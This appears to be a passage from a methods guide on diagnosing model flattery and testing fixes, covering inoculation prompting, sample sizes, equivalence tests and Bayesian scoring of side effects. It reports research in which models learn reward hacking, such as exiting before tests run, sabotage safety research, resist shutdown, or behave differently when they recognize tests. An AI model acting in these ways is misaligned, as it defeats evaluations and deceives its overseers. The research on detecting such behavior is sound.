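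The original study of emergent misalignment separated the diagnoses by changing the users' requests in the training data. Training on insecure code caused broad misalignment, but not when users had explicitly asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The answers were the same in both datasets, so the frequency of insecure code can't explain the difference. Training on a control dataset of secure code did not cause broad misalignment either.

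Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three datasets. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training data, with a remark about preparing materials for a class, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%. The teaching request therefore greatly reduced the spread of misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 some of it remained in conversations that sounded like the training data.

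Anthropic ran the equivalent experiment in reinforcement learning (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). Their models learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. This led to much worse behavior, including sabotage of safety research. When a system prompt during training described the hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked but were much less misaligned in general.

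In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Across several runs, the models learned to cheat almost every time and became more misaligned. When the training prompt stated that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case," they still cheated, but their misalignment was close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Training on a control version of the same problems, with the loopholes closed, did not make the models more misaligned.

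In another replication that Jose and Stastny cite, however, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable improvement from permission in the models they tested.

The cases where permission worked also have a rival explanation. Riché and Warncke showed in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even an arbitrary prompt, if it appears in every training example, can stop a trait from spreading to conversations without the prompt. The model may simply learn that the bad behavior goes with those words, in which case the meaning of the permission would be irrelevant.

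An experiment can test whether the prompt's meaning matters by using a prompt of the same form that does not excuse anything. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) did this with the insecure code. Misalignment fell sharply when the prompt told the model that its code often contained a subtle error. An almost identical placebo prompt, without the mention of an error, did not protect the model. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar advantage over placebos, with the strongest prompts cutting misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less. So the meaning matters, at least in fine-tuning on fixed examples.

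Another of Jose and Stastny's experiments is harder to reconcile with this. If learning to hack makes a model misbehave in other ways because it regards hacking as wrong, convincing it beforehand that hacking is fine should also protect it. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view in conversation and defended it when challenged. After RL, it was more misaligned than models that learned to hack without first training on these documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 per run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

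The researchers think that the documents could not override a link between hacking and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining, and may even have strengthened it. The label explanation would also account for the failure, because the documents were not in the prompts during RL and so could not mark the conversations where hacking was allowed. Both factors may have contributed. The practical lesson for developers is to test a change of meaning with a placebo rather than rely on the model's stated beliefs.

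The same design would suit the flattery fix. Developers could train one copy of the model on the frank appraisals after ordinary requests, and another on the same appraisals after demands for a brutal review. If the flattery comes from an agreeable character, admissions of error should rise more in the first copy. If it is a confined habit, they should hardly rise in either. Because both copies are trained on identical answers, the length or tone of those answers could not explain a difference between the copies.

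### Choosing by expected information

The simplest way to choose among several fixes is to treat each as an experiment and run the one for which the rival predictions differ the most. *GPdoemd* (2018) traces this rule to Hunter and Reiner in 1965. It is a good start, but it doesn't account for noise. A 20-point gap between two predictions is of little use if the measured rate varies by 25 points from one training run to the next.

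In 1956, Lindley had proposed measuring an experiment by the information it can be expected to provide, for cases where the aim is to gain knowledge and not to reach a decision. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, used a measure of this kind to choose between experiments when several mechanisms might explain the same phenomenon. For a fix, it is

$$I=\sum_i \pi_i\sum_y p_i(y)\,\log_2\frac{p_i(y)}{\bar p(y)}$$

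Here $\pi_i$ is the probability investigators give diagnosis $i$ before the fix, $p_i(y)$ is the probability of result $y$ under that diagnosis, and $\bar p(y)$ is the average of these probabilities across diagnoses, weighted by $\pi_i$. The measure $I$ gives, in bits, how much the diagnoses' predictions differ on average, after allowing for the uncertainty in each. With two equally likely diagnoses, 0 bits means the result can't affect the choice between them, and 1 bit means it is certain to settle it.

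The table applies this to the reward diagnosis and the agreeable character, at even odds. The probabilities are invented.

| Fix and result | If a reward favored agreement | If the model took on an agreeable character | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank appraisals: flattery falls by 30 points or more | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Frank appraisals: admissions of error rise / stay / fall | 10% / 75% / 15% | 70% / 25% / 5% | 0.30 bits |
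| Instruction not to praise weak work: admissions rise / stay / fall | 5% / 90% / 5% | 15% / 80% / 5% | 0.02 bits |
| Advice about honesty with friends: flattery falls by 10 points or more | 15% | 65% | 0.20 bits |

The instruction may work as well as the appraisals, but its effect on the admission of errors is expected to provide only about a fourteenth as much information about which diagnosis is right. The flattery rate alone provides 0.20 bits when the model trains on the distant data, but none when it trains on the failing cases.

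You can't simply add the bits from different rows. If admissions of error and disagreement with mistaken opinions tend to rise together, measuring both provides little more information than measuring one. Cost matters too. Retraining without the tutoring dataset might provide the most information, but for the same money developers could run the frank appraisals many times, with control arms.

The calculation is worth doing even with rough numbers, because even experts can choose badly without it. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a 2018 study in which experts in economics and the behavioral sciences designed a game so that rival theories would predict different play. Their design was more expensive and less informative than the one a computer found.

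*Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) warns that the most informative experiment is not always the most likely to lead to the right conclusion. Suppose the character and reward diagnoses are equally likely, and one fix produces a side effect 40% of the time if the character diagnosis is true and never if the reward diagnosis is true. Testing this fix provides 0.24 bits of information, and investigators who then back the likelier diagnosis will be right 70% of the time. Another fix produces a side effect 75% of the time under one diagnosis and 25% under the other. It provides only 0.19 bits, but investigators will be right 75% of the time. Developers who can afford only one fix should therefore choose the second, while those who can run several might prefer the first because it sometimes gives a conclusive answer.

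The measure also assumes that the list of diagnoses is complete. *GPdoemd* notes the criticism that Box and Hill's approach ranks the models against each other and so can only pick out the least inaccurate one. If every named diagnosis is wrong, a fix with a high score will still favor one of them. The calculation should therefore give the "none of these" column a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Its predictions are spread widely, so including it raises the value of fixes for which the named diagnoses make narrow predictions that could all be wrong.

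## Measuring what changed and what did not

Once the developers have chosen a fix, they need tests that can show which behaviors it changed and which it left alone. Showing that a behavior did not change is harder and usually takes more data.

The test battery covers behaviors that at least one diagnosis predicts will change, such as agreeing with mistaken opinions, and behaviors that at least one predicts will stay the same, such as confessing to errors the model did not make. Admitting real errors belongs to both groups, because the agreeable-character diagnosis predicts a rise and the reward diagnosis predicts no change. The investigators therefore need enough responses testing that behavior to confirm either outcome. The battery also includes an open search for changes that nobody listed.

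Ong and colleagues note that a side effect can show only where the affected behavior has an opportunity to occur, so each test also has to provide that opportunity. For example, a model can't admit an error in a task it did correctly. If it makes a mistake in one task out of five, 1,000 conversations give it only 200 chances to admit one, so it is better for testers to plant the mistakes themselves.

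The open search is necessary because retraining often causes changes that nobody listed. Ye and colleagues retrained a separate copy of a small model on each of 540 datasets from an expanded version of their collection and tested every copy for 18 behaviors. Among the datasets that produced their intended behavior, 96% also produced at least one other, and the average was four. Resisting shutdown, endorsing a user's delusions and arguing for faster AI development each appeared after training on more than half of the datasets. The researchers had searched for datasets with surprising effects, so training on 2,000 frank appraisals may cause fewer side effects, but tests that cover only the rows of the prediction table would still probably miss some.

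### Deciding on the tests in advance

Before training the fix, the investigators should choose the prompts, the number of responses, the person or model that will judge whether each response shows the behavior, the judge's instructions, and the score that counts as a yes. Any of these choices can affect the measured rate as much as the fix does.

Choosing prompts after seeing the answers can inflate a measured rate, and research on emergent misalignment provides an example. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study relied mainly on eight questions that its researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

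Changing the scoring rule alone can greatly change a model's score. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts a model's final answer from its text. The model's score on a set of math problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its output was identical. Developers who changed such a rule between measuring a model before and after a fix would see a 33-point change that the fix did not cause.

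The choice of cut-off for a yes is less likely to mislead, at least about the direction of a change. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) moved the cut-off score for calling a response misaligned from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same across three tasks and four models. The cut-off still matters for a prediction table, which gives sizes in points, because a rise of 10 points at one cut-off might be a rise of 6 at another.

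Investigators can still improve their tests if they do so on the unfixed model. After their first release, Ye and colleagues revised their judging instructions against transcripts that people had labeled, rewrote the shutdown prompts and switched to a newer judge. They then had to measure every starting rate again. Revising a test before a fix only takes extra time. Investigators who revise it afterward can rescore the saved responses from both models, but they can no longer be sure they didn't choose the revision for the result it gave.

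### How many responses a change takes

Suppose the model confesses to imaginary errors 10% of the time, and the investigators want to detect a fall to 7%. The usual formula for the number of responses from each model is

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The first $z$ is 1.96, for a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The second is 0.84, for 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.155 / 0.0009, or about 1,350 responses per model. With 200 responses per model, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 19%.

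Larger changes take far fewer responses to detect because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise in admitted errors from 40% to 50% takes about 385 responses per model.

### Why "no significant change" does not confirm a prediction

Suppose the testers collect only 100 responses per model, and false confessions go from 10% to 16%. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal, is about 0.2, so the change is not statistically significant. This does not confirm a diagnosis that predicted no change, because the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 14. The data are therefore consistent with the rate having doubled. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, a non-significant result can occur either because two methods are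 equivalent or because the experiment has too little data. If such a result counted as confirmation, anyone could confirm a no-change prediction by running a small enough test.

An equivalence test requires evidence for the claim of no change. The investigators choose a margin beforehand, such as 5 points. They run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the rate fell by at least 5 points and one against the hypothesis that it rose by at least 5. They confirm the prediction of no change only if they can reject both hypotheses. Knopov and Shvai (2026) show in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that, for two 5% tests, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

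The interval from −2 to 14 fails that check. If the testers collect 700 responses per model and find rates of 10% and 11%, the interval runs from −1.7 to 3.7 points, which confirms the prediction. With 10,000 responses per model, the same 1-point rise would be statistically significant, but the prediction would still hold because the rise is well within the margin.

Showing that a rate of 10% stays within 2 points takes more data than detecting the fall to 7%. If the true rate doesn't change at all, the number of responses per model is

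$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where $p$ is the rate and $m$ the margin. With 0.10 and 0.02 this comes to about 3,850. The 1.645 belongs to a one-sided 5% test. The 1.28 gives 80% power because the test can fail at either end of the margin, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% at each end.

Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.28, which would give about 2,780 responses. With no true difference, a test with that many responses would confirm equivalence only about 60% of the time, so the sample sizes in Singh's planning tables should be almost 40% larger. Singh rightly warns that the requirement grows quickly when the true change isn't zero. If false confessions rise by 1 point, showing that the change is within 2 points takes more than 11,000 responses per model.

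The 5-point margin in the flattery table requires fewer responses. False confessions, which start at 10%, need about 620 responses per model, and admitted errors, which start at 40%, need about 1,650.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce these numbers. The size of the reduction depends on how often the two models differ on the same prompt. If one confesses and the other doesn't on 8% of prompts, the 3,850 falls to about 1,700. Singh studied models compressed to use less computing power, and found that pairing reduced the requirement about fourfold compared with treating the two sets of answers as independent. The reduction will be smaller for a chatbot whose answers to the same prompt vary a lot between attempts.

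Pairing also exposes changes that cancel out. In 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, Singh found 145 with exactly equal accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Similarly, a fix could leave false confessions at 10% overall while making them rarer in discussions of poems and more common in bookkeeping. Testers should therefore report how many prompts changed in each direction, and compare those counts with how many change between two runs of the unfixed model.

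People who claim that nothing changed rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

### Similar prompts, imperfect judges and recognized tests

The sample sizes above assume that the responses are independent, which they often aren't. Ten answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, and so do answers to ten rewordings of it. If each group contains $k$ responses whose correlation is $\rho$, the required number of responses grows by a factor of $1+(k-1)\rho$. For 135 prompts with ten answers each and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, so the 1,350 responses are equivalent to about 480 independent ones. Using more prompts with fewer answers each would help. Otherwise the analysis should use clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related answers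 as a unit. Knopov and Shvai credit Miller (2024) with introducing these to language-model evaluation.

A judge's mistakes usually make changes look smaller than they are. Suppose an AI judge catches 80% of real confessions and wrongly counts 10% of other responses as confessions. A fall in the true rate from 10% to 7% then appears as a fall from 17% to 14.9%. Detecting it takes about 4,800 responses per model, compared with 1,350 with a perfect judge. Predictions of no change also become too easy to confirm, because a true rise of 6 points appears as 4.2, inside the 5-point margin. Investigators who know the judge's error rates can correct for this by narrowing the margin to 3.5 points on the measured rates.

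A judge that gives the same answer twice can still be wrong. When Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 score 100 completions for alignment more than once, 94% of the scores were identical. Its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement between judges can also mislead when a behavior is rare, since two judges that almost always answer "no" will nearly always agree. When a judge compares two texts, its choice can also depend on the order in which it sees them. Ye and colleagues showed a judge pairs of datasets in both orders and asked which looked more natural. Among the pairs where it picked a winner in both orders, its choice changed with the order 42% of the time.

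The correction above also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same before and after the fix. The frank appraisals may change the model's style, which could affect those rates, so people should label a random sample of responses from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, as Gemini may have done in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments. A fix may change how often the model recognizes tests, which would distort measurements of side effects. Suppose a model admits errors 70% of the time when it suspects a test and 30% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 25% of conversations before the fix and 60% afterwards, admissions will rise from 40% to 54%, although the model is no more honest in either situation. This could easily happen if the developers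 used the same AI to write the training conversations and the test prompts.

As a precaution, testers can base some prompts on real conversations and check whether the change is as large there. If the model writes out its reasoning, they can also count, before and after the fix, how often it mentions a test. A count of zero is only weak reassurance, because a model might recognize a test without writing about it.

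### Testing many behaviors at once

If a fix changed none of the 67 behaviors in Ong and colleagues' battery, about three would still appear to have changed in tests at the 5% level. The investigators could require a p-value below 0.05 divided by 67, but they would then miss many real changes.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a compromise. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes at or below 5%. The investigators sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its rank, divided by the number of tests and multiplied by 0.05. They find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and report that change and all those above it in the list. Here is an example with ten invented p-values:

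| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below its threshold? | Reported as a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.510 | 0.045 | No | No |
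| 10 | 0.830 | 0.050 | No | No |

The procedure identifies five changes, compared with seven without correction and two under the stricter rule of dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. The third p-value is above its own threshold but still counts because the fourth and fifth meet theirs. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related ones, but it can fail when behaviors tend to move in opposite directions.

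A correct diagnosis can easily fail when it makes many no-change predictions. If it predicts that ten behaviors will not change, and each equivalence test has 80% power, the chance that all ten tests succeed is only about 11%, even if the tests are independent. To raise that chance to 80%, each test needs about 98% power. For a behavior that occurs in 10% of responses, with an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, that takes about 7,000 responses per model.

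### Training the fix several times

All the sample sizes so far are for testing one trained copy of the model. Training again with a different random seed gives a somewhat different model, because the seed sets the order of the examples and, often, the starting values of any added parameters. Testing the first copy on more prompts does not show how much the models differ.

Some side effects disappear when a model is retrained. When Ye and colleagues retrained on the 540 datasets, 66% produced their intended behavior again by a strict standard, which required a clearly larger increase in the behavior than ordinary training data caused in 40 comparison models. By a looser standard, 75% succeeded. The old and new scores had a correlation of 0.96, and the datasets that failed mostly had weak effects to begin with. Much of the failure therefore probably comes from effects near the threshold, some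 of which had passed the first time by luck. Investigators should be most suspicious of side effects that barely meet the threshold.

Emergent misalignment is similarly unreliable in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on insecure code with two seeds each, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Someone who trained Llama-3.1-70B only once would have concluded that it was susceptible or that it wasn't, depending on the seed.

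Variation between training runs can be larger than the effect under study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training datasets by their accuracy scores. They then repeated one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than every difference they had been interpreting. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs for each version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points about 40. Reinforcement learning may be as unstable. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with the same reward. Each run's result was statistically significant by its own controls, including the one with the opposite sign.

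Some behaviors vary much less between runs. In all three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs, the model reasoned almost entirely in Greek. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports very similar rates of behavior across five fine-tuning runs on different samples of documents. The samples shared more than 80% of their documents, so the researchers regard the spread between runs as a lower bound. They also repeated only one setting.

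Collecting more responses per run can't make up for having too few runs. If the true rate of admitting errors varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, close to the 4.4 that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found for accuracy, then rates measured from 300 independent responses per run will have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Using 3,000 responses per run reduces it only to 4.1.

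With that much variation, and enough responses that sampling error is negligible, four runs each of the fix and the control give a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Showing that the difference is within 5 points takes about 12 runs of each. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each, and failed to show that the results were equivalent. They later calculated that two runs of each would have succeeded only about 3% of the time, and that they would have needed 12 even if the methods were exactly equal.

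Few teams can afford this for a large model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that most of its results come from a single model because retraining is expensive compared with running more tests. A small pilot can show which rows of the table vary little and so need few runs. A pilot of three runs may underestimate the variation, though, and Knopov and Shvai recommend planning from the upper end of the plausible range. In the analysis, each run should count as one observation, since pooling the responses from three runs would treat thousands of responses as separate experiments.

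Developers choosing which copy to release need to know how that particular copy behaves. The average over training runs matters more for judging a diagnosis, because a side effect that appears in one run out of four may be due more to chance than to the cause of the flattery. If the fix is a new system prompt, it involves no training, so the investigators only need to repeat the conversations.

### Searching for changes nobody listed

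Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline that compares a model before and after a change and describes the differences in words. It works as follows:

1. The pipeline groups prompts by topic, and both models answer the same prompts with the same settings.
2. It sets aside some of the prompts in each group for checking. All answers to one prompt stay on the same side of the split, so the check never uses a prompt that suggested the description.
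3. A strong language model reads about 20 answers from each model and writes a short description of how they differ.
4. A cheaper model receives the description and one of the answers set aside, without knowing which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
5. A statistical test checks whether these ratings separate the two models better than chance, using 80 to 400 ratings per description. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then limits false alarms across all the descriptions.
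6. The strong model summarizes the surviving descriptions into themes.

To test the pipeline on known changes, the researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy instructed to adopt a hidden persona, four times for each of 36 personas. The prompts covered all 36 personas, but the researchers judged recovery only from the 35 groups of prompts about the other personas. In every run, an AI judge matched at least one surviving description from those groups to the hidden persona. The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

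This was a fairly easy test. The researchers had chosen personas that show up clearly in open-ended text, and an instruction to adopt one probably changes a model's answers more than a typical side effect does. The pipeline also had up to 35 chances to find each persona. Nearly all of its descriptions passed the statistical check, but only about 65% of the prompt groups yielded one that matched the persona. The other groups typically yielded descriptions of a related but less specific trait. A description that passes can therefore distinguish the two models without identifying what changed.

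The researchers then compared three real pairs of models. In reasoning distillation, developers had trained a Llama model on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. In knowledge editing, the researchers changed ten facts directly in a model's parameters. In unlearning, earlier researchers had trained a model to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed the check, over three runs of the pipeline:

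| Change to the model | Statements about values and personality (135 descriptions tested) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50 tested) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected, but was also more likely to reject harm and support human supervision. The edited model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the ten edits concerned Tirana, Albania's capital. It also endorsed domination and justified harm more often, although a conventional test that only compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change in its persona. The unlearned model more often gave blank, vague or wrong completions of the Wikipedia sentences.

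The empty cell for unlearning doesn't show that the model's values stayed the same, just as a non-significant result doesn't confirm a prediction of no change. With 400 ratings per description, the pipeline can miss a difference if the ratings separate the two models with an AUROC below about 0.6. It examined short answers to single prompts, so it could also have missed rare behaviors and those that develop over a long conversation. The three runs repeated the search, but the distilled and unlearned models were each trained only once, so the results don't show whether retraining would produce the same side effects.

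For the flattery fix, the investigators could run the same search on the control arm and set aside the differences that appear in both. They should measure any remaining change again with new prompts, because a search that keeps the strongest differences tends to overstate them. The pipeline costs about 9 cents per description, which is negligible next to the cost of training. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares a similar method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder. In the first, a language model lists the differences between pairs of answers and then groups them. The second finds features that are active more often in one model's answers.

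Researchers can also search inside the models. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, run the original and changed models on the same 200 million tokens of general text and train a second network to break down the activations of both into a shared set of features. They find which features became stronger or weaker, have a language model describe them, and group the descriptions into subjects such as chemistry or law. Their method, MNEME, requires neither the training data nor a list of behaviors to test.

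MNEME detects side effects but does not predict them, despite the paper's subtitle, because it needs the activations of a model that has already been changed. In one experiment, the researchers made models forget dangerous knowledge of biology. For two Llama models, MNEME flagged more than 90% of the school and university subjects in which performance had dropped, compared with 47% for random guessing. But their measure ignores false alarms, so a method that flagged every subject would score 100%. When they fine-tuned a model on ordinary instructions, MNEME found 92.9% of the harmful changes, but GPT-4o did slightly better, at 94.1%, by guessing which harms such training would cause.

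MNEME could still suggest rows for the battery. If a feature for apologies became much stronger after the frank appraisals, the testers would know to check whether the model now apologizes too much. They would still have to measure the apologies, because a change in a feature doesn't guarantee a change in behavior. Kassem and colleagues also caution that their results are correlations.

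## Scoring the results and deciding what counts as confirmed

After the tests, the investigators have the measured changes and the probabilities they gave to those changes before the fix. They must decide how strongly the results favor one diagnosis over another, and when a match is good enough to rely on.

A smaller table than the one for flattery shows the arithmetic. According to diagnosis A, the model flatters because it is generally eager to please, which also affects what it reports about its own work. According to diagnosis B, it learned only to praise work that users show it. The developers train the model on frank appraisals of such work. The investigators then check whether it flatters less in other settings, makes fewer false reports (such as claiming to have checked a calculation it never checked), or refuses more requests, and whether its math scores drop.

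### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio for a result is its probability under A divided by its probability under B. If a predicted change doesn't happen, the investigators use the probabilities of its not happening, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose everything happens except the fall in false reports:

| Possible result | Probability under A | Probability under B | Did it happen? | Likelihood ratio |
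|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery falls in other settings | 0.7 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 |
| False reports fall | 0.6 | 0.2 | No | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |
| Refusals rise | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 1 |
| Math scores hold | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | 1 |

If the results are independent under each diagnosis, the ratios multiply, giving 3.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 1.75. Bayes' rule then updates the odds between the diagnoses:

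$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{results})}{P(B\mid \text{results})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{results}\mid A)}{P(\text{results}\mid B)}$$

Investigators who began with even odds now have odds of 1.75 to 1 in favor of diagnosis A, a probability of 64%. If false reports had also fallen, the odds would have been 10.5 to 1, a probability of 91%.

Two of the four results did not help distinguish the diagnoses. Both diagnoses gave the rise in refusals a 50% chance and stable math scores a 90% chance, so more results like these would leave A at 64%. Counting correct predictions would hide this and produce a tie, since both were right about math, A was right about flattery elsewhere, B was right about false reports, and both favored neither outcome on refusals. The likelihood ratio slightly favors A because B gave the fall in flattery only a 20% chance, while A gave unchanged false reports a 40%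 chance.

Predictions can look successful merely because they name common side effects. In the larger set of fine-tuned models that Ye and colleagues tested, AI auditors made 1,030 predictions that missed the behavior a dataset was designed to produce. Of these, 28% named another behavior that the dataset did produce, compared with 17% expected by chance. But most of that 28% named resistance to shutdown or agreement with delusions, which are common side effects whatever the data. Without those two behaviors, only 9% of the misses named a real effect, compared with 12% expected by chance.

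Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend a logarithmic scale for the strength of evidence. (Political scientists use process tracing to explain a single event from evidence within the case.) They measure strength in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that investigators can add results instead of multiplying them. The four results total 5.4 − 3.0 + 0 + 0 = 2.4 decibels. By analogy with sound, this evidence is slightly too weak to notice, since the smallest change in loudness that people notice is about 3 decibels. Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, for decisive evidence. On a more lenient scale based on Jeffreys, which Mayo (2025) reproduces in *Severe Testing*, a ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" and one between 10 and 30 is "strong."

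A correct prediction can count against the diagnosis that made it, as Bennett (2014) points out in *Process Tracing with Bayes*. If false reports had fallen and a third diagnosis had given that a 95% chance, A would have become less likely relative to the third diagnosis, even though A's prediction was correct.

### Results that move together

The multiplication above assumed that the results were independent, but a single model's behaviors often change together. Suppose the investigators also test whether the model agrees less with mistaken opinions, again giving this a probability of 0.7 under A and 0.2 under B. If both this and the fall in flattery elsewhere happen, multiplying 3.5 by 3.5 gives 12.25, which would put A at 92%.

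This probably counts the same evidence twice. Once a model has become less flattering in other settings, it is likely to agree less with mistaken opinions, whatever caused the first change. The second ratio should therefore use the probability of the second result given both the diagnosis and the first result. If that probability is 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B, the second ratio is only 1.1, which makes the combined ratio 3.9 and the probability of A 80%. The error grows quickly with more behaviors. Five behaviors with a ratio of 3.5 each would give 525 to 1 if investigators treated them as independent, though together they might contain little more information than one.

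Fairfield and Charman stress that two results can depend on each other under one hypothesis but not under another. If A implied that the two behaviors should change together and B implied that they were unrelated, the second result could have a ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which is higher than it would have had alone. Investigators therefore have to ask, separately for each diagnosis, how much the first result changes their expectation of the second, rather than apply a standard discount for correlation.

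Records of earlier fixes and control arms can show how often two behaviors changed together when the cause was something else. Without such records, it is safer to group behaviors that look related, such as the several kinds of agreement with users, and count each group as one result. This grouping can still miss links like those that Hahm and colleagues created, which can make even unrelated-looking behaviors change together.

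### How forecasting accuracy limits the evidence

A likelihood ratio is only as good as the probabilities that go into it, and these depend on how reliably investigators can derive side effects from a diagnosis. Suppose that A predicts a change, B predicts no change, and derivations are right a fraction $p$ of the time. If the change happens, its probability was $p$ under A and $1-p$ under B, so the likelihood ratio is

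$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p$ at 63%, the figure for machine-learning researchers in Ye and colleagues' study, the ratio is 0.63 / 0.37, or 1.7 to 1. This is the highest ratio that one result can give. The ratio would be 1.3 if B made no clear prediction and gave the change a 50% chance, and 1 if B also predicted the change.

When $p$ is 63%, each independent result multiplies the odds by 1.7, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about six results (five give 14 to 1 and six give 24 to 1). When $p$ is 86%, the figure for the frontier model in the same study, one result gives 6.1 to 1 and two give 38 to 1. Reaching Fairfield and Charman's standard of 1,000 to 1 takes 13 results at 63% and four at 86%.

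These numbers assume that every prediction comes true. At 63% accuracy, a correct diagnosis has only a 6% chance of getting all six right. Each failure cancels one success, so the diagnosis needs six more successes than failures, which takes more than 20 independent results on average. The diagnoses disagree on only four rows of the flattery table. Even if all four rows favored the same diagnosis over a rival, a single fix would give investigators with 63% accuracy only about 8 to 1 in that diagnosis's favor.

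The calculation rests on several assumptions that favor the method:

- The two diagnoses predict opposite outcomes, and one of them is true.
- Derivations are equally accurate for both diagnoses, and for changes and non-changes.
- The results are independent, so repeating the same fix with new random seeds does not count as a new result. It measures the side effect more precisely, but an error in deriving the prediction would affect every run.
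- The accuracy that Ye and colleagues measured also applies to predictions from a diagnosis, although their forecasters worked from training data.

The 86% is probably too high, because 23 of its points came from the model's usual answer, resistance to shutdown. Correctly predicting such a common effect should have a ratio near 1.

More specific predictions can be stronger evidence even if they are right less often. When only the intended behavior counted as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time. If their errors were spread evenly over the other seven options, each wrong option came up about 11% of the time, and a correct answer would provide evidence of a little under 2 to 1. On the same assumption, the model's 57% would give about 9 to 1. Investigators should therefore prefer predictions that name a particular, otherwise unlikely change over predictions that something in a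 broad area will get better or worse.

### Four tests from political science

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the different ways evidence can test an explanation. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts Van Evera's tests by whether passing is necessary for accepting a hypothesis, sufficient, both or neither. The names help investigators work out what a side effect could show before they run the experiment. Each example below uses invented probabilities to test the general trait, A, against the confined lesson, B.

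| Test | Example of a side effect | Chance under A | Chance under B | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
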